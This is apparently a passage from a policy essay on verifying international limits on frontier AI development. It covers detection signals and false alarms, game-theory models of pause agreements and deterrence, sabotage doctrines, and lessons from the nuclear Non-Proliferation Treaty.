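Enforcers can also look at what research produces. Some people who defied a ban would publish their work, perhaps out of conviction, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers as part of its nuclear monitoring. Testers might notice that a company's model has improved much more than its declared training can explain. Inspectors with a warrant could search for notes and experiment logs, which researchers keep because the work is hard without them. Reading published papers requires no permission, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, and searching in another country requires the consent of its government.

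### False alarms

Each of these signals will sometimes flag someone innocent. Suppose enforcers watch 2,000 suspects, 5% of whom run a secret project, and a signal flags 60% of the real projects and 5% of the innocent suspects. These numbers are assumptions, and the 5% false positive rate is optimistic for a signal like unusual electricity use.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 suspects run secret projects, and a signal flags 60 of them along with 95 of the 1,900 innocent suspects. Only 60 of the 155 flagged suspects, or about 39%, are guilty. An accusation based on the signal would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though the signal is twelve times as likely to flag a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If only 1% of the suspects ran secret projects and the signal were equally accurate, about 11% of those flagged would be guilty.

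Enforcers can wait for a second signal of the same quality before acting. If the two signals are independent, both will flag 36 of the real projects and about 5 innocent suspects, so a suspect flagged twice has about an 88% chance of being guilty. But 64 projects then escape instead of 40, which could weaken deterrence. In the decision model, a developer facing a strong response complied only if enforcers discovered more than about 52% of secret projects. One signal is enough to meet that threshold, at 60%, but requiring both lowers the discovery rate to 36%. Acting whenever at least one signal flags a suspect would catch 84 projects, along with about 185 innocent suspects.

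Two signs of secret AI development often aren't fully independent. A satellite image of a new data centre and a jump in the local power supply both come from the same building, so the second adds little to the first. An informant's report or a missing shipment is better confirmation because an ordinary data centre wouldn't normally produce either. Weak evidence can still be useful if enforcers use it to decide where to look next rather than whom to punish. Scher argues this even for polygraphs.

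### What exclusion takes away

Following up a suspicion is much easier if the suspect belongs to the regime. Of the 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves and accepted monitoring, and another 5 apply to declared chips. They include resident auditors, automated review of a company's code, and regular statements signed by several employees in different divisions. An excluded state has no duty to declare anything and no reason to admit auditors.

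Eight of the remaining mechanisms concern covert projects. Three of these (interviews, search warrants and lie detection) need the host government's cooperation, and a fourth, a public statement by leaders that secret projects are a serious offence, gathers no evidence. That leaves whistleblowers, two kinds of intelligence gathering and sting operations.

| Signal | Suspect inside the regime | Excluded state |
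|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors count production and sales | Foreign sellers' records remain; domestic factories go uncounted |
| Data centres | Satellite images, then a visit | Satellite images only |
| Unaccounted computing | Inspectors compare meters with declared work | No declaration to compare |
| Money | Audits and bank records | Payments that cross a border, and whatever the state publishes |
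| People | Protected channels, interviews, resident auditors | Informants who can get word out, and espionage |
| Research | Review of code, plans and logs | Published papers, and what informants and spies supply |

An excluded company in the regulator's own country is harder to monitor than a licensed one but easier than an excluded one abroad. It may have declared nothing, but the police can get a warrant, and its bank and electricity supplier will answer questions. Enforcers lose some routine paperwork when they exclude a domestic company, but they lose most of what they would use to check a suspicion when the company is abroad.

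Baker and colleagues note that when a party to an agreement turns inspectors away, the others can presume that it is cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a state that never joined will turn inspectors away whether or not it has a secret project, so its refusal is not evidence that it has one. Even under an agreement, the strongest inspection right of this sort has never been used. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any facility in any other member state at short notice, but none has done so.

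The false-alarm example can show the combined effect, again with assumed numbers. Suppose that without inspectors the signal flags only 30% of real projects, and that exclusion prompts more suspects to try, so that 20% of the 2,000 run a project instead of 5%. The enforcers now flag 120 real projects and 80 innocent suspects. Their accusations are right 60% of the time, up from 39%, but they miss 280 projects, up from 40.

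## How much detection deters, and for how long

Enforcers can deter a secret project without being certain to find it. Compliance brings a state a dependable benefit, while the benefit of cheating is uncertain, so even a moderate chance of discovery may make cheating not worth the risk. No existing AI agreement can show how large that chance must be, so the answers come from formal models. Unlike the single-actor decision model, these include the enforcers as players who must agree to pay for inspections and be willing to act on the results.

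### A game between two states

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a game-theory model of this kind in November 2026. In it, a leading country and a follower six months behind consider pausing frontier development for 36 months while both continue safety research. If they agree, either can still continue development in secret. The table gives a country's payoff in each case.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
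|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | Cooperation: 2.5 | Waiting while the rival advances: 0.6 |
| The country advances | Unanswered breakout: 3.2 | Contested race: 1.0 |

In Gan's model, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. If both pause, they share control equally and run a 10% risk of catastrophe. Pausing subtracts 0.2, so cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. A country that breaks out gains full control, but runs a 20% risk of catastrophe and loses 0.8 to development. In a contested race, the risk is 40% and the two countries again share control. Gan chose all these inputs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

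Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether its rival holds back (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although they would prefer the 2.5 from both holding back.

Monitoring changes the gamble. If inspectors find a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of a timely finding reaches

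(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

In the decision model's strong-response case, deterrence required a detection probability of about 52%. The requirement is lower here mainly because cooperation is worth more than three-quarters as much as a successful breakout, while compliance in the earlier example was worth less than a third as much as a successful covert project.

A 32% chance of discovery also means that 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. The agreement deters only a government that weighs the risks and rewards as Gan assumes. A government that values control more highly, or underestimates the inspectors, might attempt a breakout anyway and would have a good chance of succeeding.

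### What the parties will pay

In the model, findings arrive at random while someone is cheating, at a constant average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The window is initially 12 months long, the time the follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. For a 32% chance of at least one finding in 12 months, inspectors need an average rate of 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

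Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of m, so this rate lowers it by about 0.86. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than a contested race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. The highest rate both will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

Under these inputs, two governments could agree to enough detection to make cheating unprofitable, but not enough to make it unlikely to succeed. Even at the highest rate of findings both would accept, a breakout that began on the first day of the pause would succeed about 51% of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and impose a loss of 5.2 on each country, more than twice what cooperation is worth.

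### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because research has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more hardware, so it needs less time to catch up with the paused leader.

At the start, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. This is because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that share shrinks as the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. After a year of compliance, extra computing power cuts the catch-up time to 8.61 months, and after two years to 5.74.

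A shorter window requires more frequent findings to give the same 32% chance. At month 24, inspectors would need a rate of 0.0667, but neither country will pay for more than 0.0556. The required rate reaches that maximum at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but at month 24 paying for the inspections would leave each country with 0.70 from cooperation, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race. Both would rather end the agreement, even if neither has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

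The date moves a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
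| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's research capacity but is still six months behind | Never starts |

When rivals are more alike, the follower catches up sooner. In the last row it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring could make even that agreement workable, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

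The weakest assumption may be that overtaking a frozen rival brings a lasting advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either side builds such AI. The game also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out the false alarms that make real signals hard to act on.

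### Plan A and its clock

Gan presents the model partly as a test for Plan A, the scenario behind one of the estimates of hidden computing power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. They pause in 2035, when their systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040.

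During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites and make their research transparent. Each government regulates its own companies and can check on the other. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

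According to the same article, if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or they could build the centres in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war.

A five-year pause is longer than any agreement in the table, but the kill switches address the reason detection deters for only a limited time. A cheat can use chips installed during the pause. If its rival discovers the cheating and can switch off those chips, the cheat has only its older and hidden ones. The rival must still discover the cheating in time, and each government must trust the other not to use the switch without cause.

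Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether someone broke a rule, but doesn't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. This happens in the game at month 18.9, when both countries lose interest in an agreement that nobody has broken. Plan A at least includes both leading powers, and would eventually admit every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Under a closed tier, countries are expected to show restraint even though they are excluded.

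### What exclusion changes

In the game both countries stop. The following variation is not Gan's, and it changes one number to represent a side that has to stop while others keep privileges it lacks. Compliance is worth 1.5 to the excluded side instead of 2.5. A breakout is still worth 3.2 and a contested race 1.0. The required chance of discovery becomes

(3.2 − 1.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 77%

With a 12-month window, deterring the excluded side takes 0.123 findings a month, almost four times the baseline rate. But that side now gains only 0.5 by complying instead of racing, so it would agree to pay for at most 0.5/27, or 0.019, findings a month, less than a sixth of what deterrence requires. The other side couldn't solve this by paying the whole bill, because its own share alone would cost 3.3, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation.

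A smaller drop in value can also end the agreement. With everything else at the baseline, the agreement fails on its first day if compliance is worth less than about 2.26 to either side, so losing a tenth of the benefits of cooperation is enough to break it.

Holding the other payoffs fixed is unrealistic, because an excluded side would probably also do worse in an open race. If compliance is worth only 1.5 to that side because it has a smaller share of control, the same formulas give it a race payoff of 0.33. The required chance of discovery then falls to 59%, but the monitoring needed (0.075) still exceeds what the side would accept (0.043). A breakout may also be worth less against licensed rivals that never stopped development. If a breakout is worth 2.0, compliance 1.5 and a race 1.0, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

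Other changes make deterrence harder. In the original game, complying while a rival advances is worth only 0.6, less than a contested race. A state in that position would prefer to race even if inspectors were certain to catch it. The 77% is therefore not an estimate for any real country. The detection probability needed to deter a real country could be lower, or there might be no probability high enough.

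A simpler game leads to a similar result. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in compliance hardware, set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of winning a race at 1.5. They assume a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and count losing as 0. A state that cheats first gains on average only if

1.5 × 0.9 × (its chance of winning) > 1

so the agreement is stable while that chance stays below 74%. Fast detection keeps it near 50% between equals, because the rival can respond before the cheat builds a lead. The result depends heavily on the prize: if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

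If exclusion cuts the value of cooperation from 1 to 0.6, the same proportion as in the variation above, the limit falls to 44%, and an evenly matched state would cheat even if its rival found out at once. A weak state might still hold back because its chance of winning would be far below 44%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer a reluctant leader concessions to make joining worthwhile. By the same reasoning, licensed countries could offer concessions to an excluded one.

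### Fear of a shared catastrophe

Some researchers think these games exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual assumptions behind racing to superintelligence, that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack the project before it finished, its developers might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

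If so, a state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspectors would mostly have to reassure each state that the other is holding back, and they could do this even if they were far from perfect.

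The disagreement with Gan is over how dangerous a lone breakout is. In the agreement game, a lone breakout carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34% and the other inputs stayed the same, breaking out would be worth less than cooperating, and nobody would need deterring. No one can measure this risk, and governments may well judge it differently.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe won't restrain anyone once a race is under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system costs 1 and that the system turns out safe half the time. A safe system is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. If the system is unsafe, each side loses 100. The first to deploy can expect 5 − 50 − 1 = −46 and the other side −50, so going first is better by 4. If each side would lose 1,000 instead,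 the figures are −496 and −500, and going first is still better by 4. The catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so its size doesn't change the difference between going first and going second.

Tan adds that a state which considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. They model the choice before a race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

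This makes the two positions easier to reconcile than they first appear, since a trust dilemma also leads to a race when each side expects one. A state's choice depends on what it believes about its rival. Under a closed licensing regime, the excluded state knows that its rivals are building frontier AI with permission, which puts it close to the position Tan describes. It could still have some reason to hold back if a second project would add risks of its own, which Tan's calculation leaves out. In the agreement game, for example, the chance of catastrophe doubles when both countries advance.

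### When inspection is itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why states seldom agree to avoid arms races, even though the races are wasteful. As Katzke and Futerman recount the argument, inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. A state may then prefer an arms race to that exposure.

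Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security a country could lose through inspections. If each country also loses 0.5 in security, its gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the agreement fails just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

Whether AI inspections would reveal that much depends on what they cover. Katzke and Futerman cite Vaynman and Volpe, who expect arms control to succeed when military uses of a technology are easy to tell from civilian ones and when the technology isn't used throughout the armed forces and the economy. General-purpose AI fits neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would fit them better, because building superintelligence requires the very largest data centres and nobody depends on it yet. States could also keep their training clusters separate from the computers that serve their armed forces.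 Katzke and Futerman concede that their argument depends on training continuing to need very large data centres.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts the leak of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of its proposal. An excluded state might face that drawback without the corresponding benefit if inspectors from licensed countries could enter its data centres but it had no right to enter theirs.

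Information about a rival can also change how carefully a state works. According to Gan, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) works out how much safety states choose when they know more or less about each other's capabilities, and how the risk depends on this uncertainty and on how decisive winning would be. More information needn't make everyone safer. An inspection might show a state that it is a year ahead and has time for another round of tests, or that its rival is a month behind and could overtake it during testing. A regime that publishes what inspectors find could therefore discourage secret projects and still lead open ones to rush.

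### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

Detection deters only if the cheat expects a response. Sanctions are the mildest response, and they usually let the cheat keep what it built. Suppose the other country in the agreement game imposed sanctions but didn't restart its programme. To deter cheating, the sanctions would have to reduce the cheat's payoff by more than 0.7, the difference between a breakout and cooperation, even if discovery were certain. With a 32% chance of discovery, they would have to reduce it by 2.2. For the excluded side in the variation, the figure is 5.3, which is more than the breakout is worth. Suppliers also have less to withhold from a state that already can't buy the best chips, and sanctions hurt the countries that impose them.

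Resuming the race is a stronger threat, but it is believable only if the country making it would accept the risks of racing. In the baseline it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait 0.6. Gan also tried harsher risks from the simulation behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3%. With those figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

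The danger of a race makes cheating less attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it also makes a threat to race harder to believe. Aarne and Petrie assume that an agreement collapses when one side discovers a violation, though they acknowledge that real violations range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. They also warn that an agreement based on verification alone would leave both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off an unusually fast race. Licensed developers may not be able to threaten an excluded actor with a renewed race, because they never stopped racing.

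In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on sabotage for deterrence. They expect that if a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also think states will break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

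A rival could escalate in stages. It might begin by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt a training run or make the developers' chips fail more often. It could move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and their power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal insiders. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain these stages to each other in advance, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

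The loss from sabotage falls on the state building the system, so it doesn't cancel out of that state's decision in the way Tan says the fear of a shared catastrophe does. But Tan also gives a reason to distrust the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, whereas waiting in his AI race protects nobody from a rival's mistake.

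Another objection is that a strike meant to be limited could escalate. Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals might attack a superintelligence project, but they treat this risk as a reason not to start one. They think the prospect of such a conflict may be enough to deter states that understand the danger. It may not deter a government that misjudges the danger.

Sabotage that is very hard to detect avoids escalation but may not deter developers. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this gives an attacker useful cover. But a developer that blames a software fault will fix it and try again, without learning that anyone meant to punish it.

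A state must also find a data centre before it can sabotage it, so sabotage mostly threatens large, visible projects. In the decision model, the threat of sabotage raises the chance of stopping an open project much more than the chance of stopping a hidden one. When that happens, a developer starts to prefer secrecy. The threat may deter a rival from building a gigawatt site but encourage it to use several smaller ones. An excluded state could also use the same methods against the licensed projects, whose locations it probably knows.

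## What states shut out of the nuclear tier did

The payoffs in the deterrence models are invented, but for nuclear weapons there is a record of what excluded states did. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has divided the world into five permitted owners of nuclear weapons and everyone else. Belfield and others want to borrow from it because it is the best-documented closed tier in existence. Applying its lessons to AI is still an analogy, and it works much better on some points than on others.

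### A tier with a closing date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other state can qualify, regardless of its conduct. A country that tested later, as India did in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

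Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping states without them to make any. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have their arsenals, and other members have complained about this for most of that time.

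The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration by counting, weighing and sampling, and they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of enough of the most sensitive material for one bomb. The agency puts that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics think a bomb could need between a half and an eighth as much. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can find a diversion before the weapon is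 finished.

### What the excluded states did

Most of these states complied with the treaty. It has roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons, and Baker cites a count by the political scientist Philipp Bleek in which seven, or under 4%, pursued the bomb while they were members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Many of the others never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, so their compliance can't all be credited to the treaty.

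| Course taken | State | Position under the treaty | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid it as a member | Iraq | Member throughout | Inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 war |
| | Libya | Member throughout | Libya gave it up in December 2003 |
| | North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 |
| Stayed outside | Israel | Never joined | Widely believed to have weapons; neither confirms nor denies it |
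| | India | Never joined | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| | Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 |
| Gave up or stopped under pressure | Sweden | Ratified in 1970 | Sweden abandoned it after a long domestic argument |
| | South Korea | Ratified in 1975 | Stopped in the 1970s under American pressure |
| | Taiwan | Ratified in 1970 | Stopped under American pressure, finally in 1988 |
| | South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six weapons in secret, then dismantled them |

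In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq had declared and the IAEA inspected. Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, but the decision model predicts this shift to secret work when enforcers get better at stopping open projects and no better at finding hidden ones.

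India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't violate it by building weapons. They still concealed a good deal about their programs, because other countries could punish them anyway. Israel misled American visitors about its reactor at Dimona during the 1960s, Pakistan denied for years that it was building a bomb, and India called its 1974 explosion peaceful.

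Narang argues that Sweden and Switzerland did not build a bomb because of domestic doubts about whether it would deter the Soviet Union or make them less safe. Neither technology nor foreign interference was the obstacle in Sweden. South Korea and Taiwan had serious enemies and wanted the weapon more, but they depended on Washington for their defence. In Taiwan, the final American pressure relied on information from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who informed for the CIA before he left for the United States in 1988.

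### Iran

Iran doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, and both the law and the facts are in dispute. It has belonged to the treaty since 1970 and says that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enriching its own uranium. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment. The United States has at times denied that this right exists and at other times negotiated over how much enrichment to allow.

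A second legal dispute concerned when Iran had to declare new plants. The enrichment plant it was building at Natanz became public in 2002. The rules that then applied to Iran required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iran argued that it had done nothing wrong by not declaring Natanz earlier. The IAEA's board nevertheless found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, because it had also failed to report work with nuclear material. By then Iran had agreed to declare plants as soon as it decided to build them, but it withdrew that agreement in 2007. The agency maintained that Iran could not withdraw on its own. In 2009 a second secret plant, at Fordow, came to light.

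The factual dispute is over whether Iran intended to build a bomb. Iran denies ever having wanted one, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had run a weapons programme and halted it in 2003. Baker finds the denial hard to reconcile with how highly Iran has enriched uranium and how many sites it has hidden. Narang classes Iran as a hedger, a state that stops short of building a weapon. Even officials in a hedger's government may have no clear answer to whether the state is building a bomb.

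In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft later bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan, all of which Iran had declared by then. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. A government weighing whether to declare its own plants could conclude that declaring a site also gives its location to an enemy, although Iran had such determined enemies in large part because of its earlier concealment.

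### How often hiding worked

Narang sorted every known attempt by strategy, and MIT News' *How countries go nuclear* gives the totals. At least 29 states have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Of those 10, six sprinted, counting India's final push, and three were sheltered by a great power. Ten states tried to build the bomb in secret, and only South Africa succeeded. These groups add up to 19, so unless some state is counted twice, all nine failures were states that tried in secret.

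One success in ten is weaker evidence against hiding than it seems, partly because ten is a small number. Treated as a random sample, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. Hiders also hid because other countries could stop them, whereas nobody could stop the sprinters, so a hider that had built openly might have failed even sooner. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which Narang classes as sheltered, all hid much of their work too. If they count as hiders, the success rate rises to four in thirteen.

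South Africa had two advantages that later states with secret programmes lacked. It was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to enter its enrichment plant, and it was far from the regions the superpowers watched most closely. The US government suspected a weapons programme but knew little about it, and most of the world found out only when South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled an arsenal.

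If a one-in-ten chance was even roughly right, why did states try? In the decision model's terms, with the earlier values of 10 for the capability, 5 for the penalty and 0.3 for the cost of secrecy, hiding at those odds is worth

0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.8

against 2 for complying. The capability would have to be worth more than 90 before hiding paid. Some leaders may indeed have valued it that highly. Some may have expected much better odds. Others may have thought the penalty small, and if it were zero, a capability worth 29 would be enough. Narang suggests that leaders often expected to lose the programme but keep power. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did exactly that when Israel destroyed his secret reactor in 2007. He stayed in office for another seventeen years.

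Narang's decision tree classifies over 85% of historical cases correctly, based on the threat a state faces, its alliances and its domestic consensus. Tobias Switzer, reviewing Narang, calls it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model, partly because it considers threats only after a state has decided it wants a bomb. Another reviewer, Douglas Shaw, points out that Narang studied only states that had considered nuclear weapons. Narang's results therefore can't be used to estimate how many states a closed tier tempts to seek them.

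### What inspectors missed, and the Additional Protocol

Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which inspectors failed to notice while visiting the declared ones. The inspectors also missed Yugoslavia's research and South Korea's purchases abroad. Routine inspection exposed only one of the seven members that pursued weapons, North Korea, when measurements in 1992 indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

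One in seven is a poor detection rate for the IAEA, but foreign intelligence agencies, defectors and, in Iraq's case, a war exposed most of the cases it missed. According to Baker, every weapons programme whose secret facilities the older safeguards missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the treaty, which North Korea left before acquiring its own.

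The embarrassing case was Iraq, where inspectors with wartime powers discovered a large programme after the country's defeat in 1991. It had come close to a weapon, and some of it was in buildings next to the ones their colleagues had been inspecting. The negotiators of the original safeguards had left this gap more or less knowingly. According to the accounts Baker collects, they expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them, thought most states could not make nuclear fuel entirely on their own, and doubted that anyone would accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

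Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose standard text the IAEA approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must report much more, including the manufacture of centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up stray uranium particles. Samples taken this way at three suspected sites in Iran contained man-made particles that Iran struggled to explain.

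Baker counts no major failure under the Additional Protocol but calls it nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons-related work while applying it. The Protocol is also voluntary. Syria had not adopted it when it built its reactor, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Even where the Protocol applies, the IAEA needs time to reach a conclusion. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Protocol, and the agency still could not rule out undeclared activity in 60 of them.

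Baker found that inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn where a secret plant might be, and that nothing else could replace those tips. Inspectors add credibility, because a uranium particle on a swab is evidence that a rival's allies can examine for themselves.

### Suppliers and smugglers

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. The group is the nearest nuclear equivalent of the American chip controls.

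At almost the same time, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. Pakistan bought the components it could not make, often from European firms, and enriched uranium for its own weapons. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its middlemen avoided controls on finished centrifuges by ordering parts separately from workshops in several countries, including a workshop in Malaysia that made thousands of components for Libya.

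The suppliers' rules and the network coexisted for about fifteen years. The rules probably slowed Khan's customers and made everything more expensive. They also created the network's business, because customers would not have paid smugglers' prices for goods they could buy openly. Intelligence services eventually used informants to penetrate the network, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had found the equipment much easier to buy than to make work, and had not enriched uranium for a bomb.

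The opposite worry is that civilian nuclear assistance spreads weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in 2009 using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced a security threat. If he is right, the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology partly undermined its aim of preventing the spread of weapons.

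A government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so some civilian assistance may be a result of weapons ambitions rather than a cause of them. Nicholas Miller disputes the link on other grounds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a civilian programme adds technical skill, but argues that it also draws attention that makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions on fuel and equipment. Both arguments could be right, since civilian help makes a weapons programme easier to start but also raises the chance of detection (d) and the loss if caught (L). Which effect is larger depends on whether suppliers are prepared to cut off fuel and equipment.

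### Sanctions that worked before anyone used them

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the bad reputation of sanctions against nuclear programmes rests on a biased sample. That reputation comes from North Korea, Pakistan and others that built weapons in spite of sanctions. States deterred by the threat of sanctions never start a programme, so the only states sanctioned are those that weighed the threat and carried on.

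Suppose ten states consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions dissuades eight. The other two build one anyway, despite being sanctioned. An observer who counts only the sanctions imposed would see two failures in two attempts, although the policy stopped 80% of the states it was aimed at.

To look for states that the threat of sanctions had deterred, Miller compared states by how much they depended on the United States, before and after Congress made sanctions close to automatic in the late 1970s. He found in his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), that dependent states were less likely to pursue weapons under the new policy, and that this accounted for most of the decline in new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

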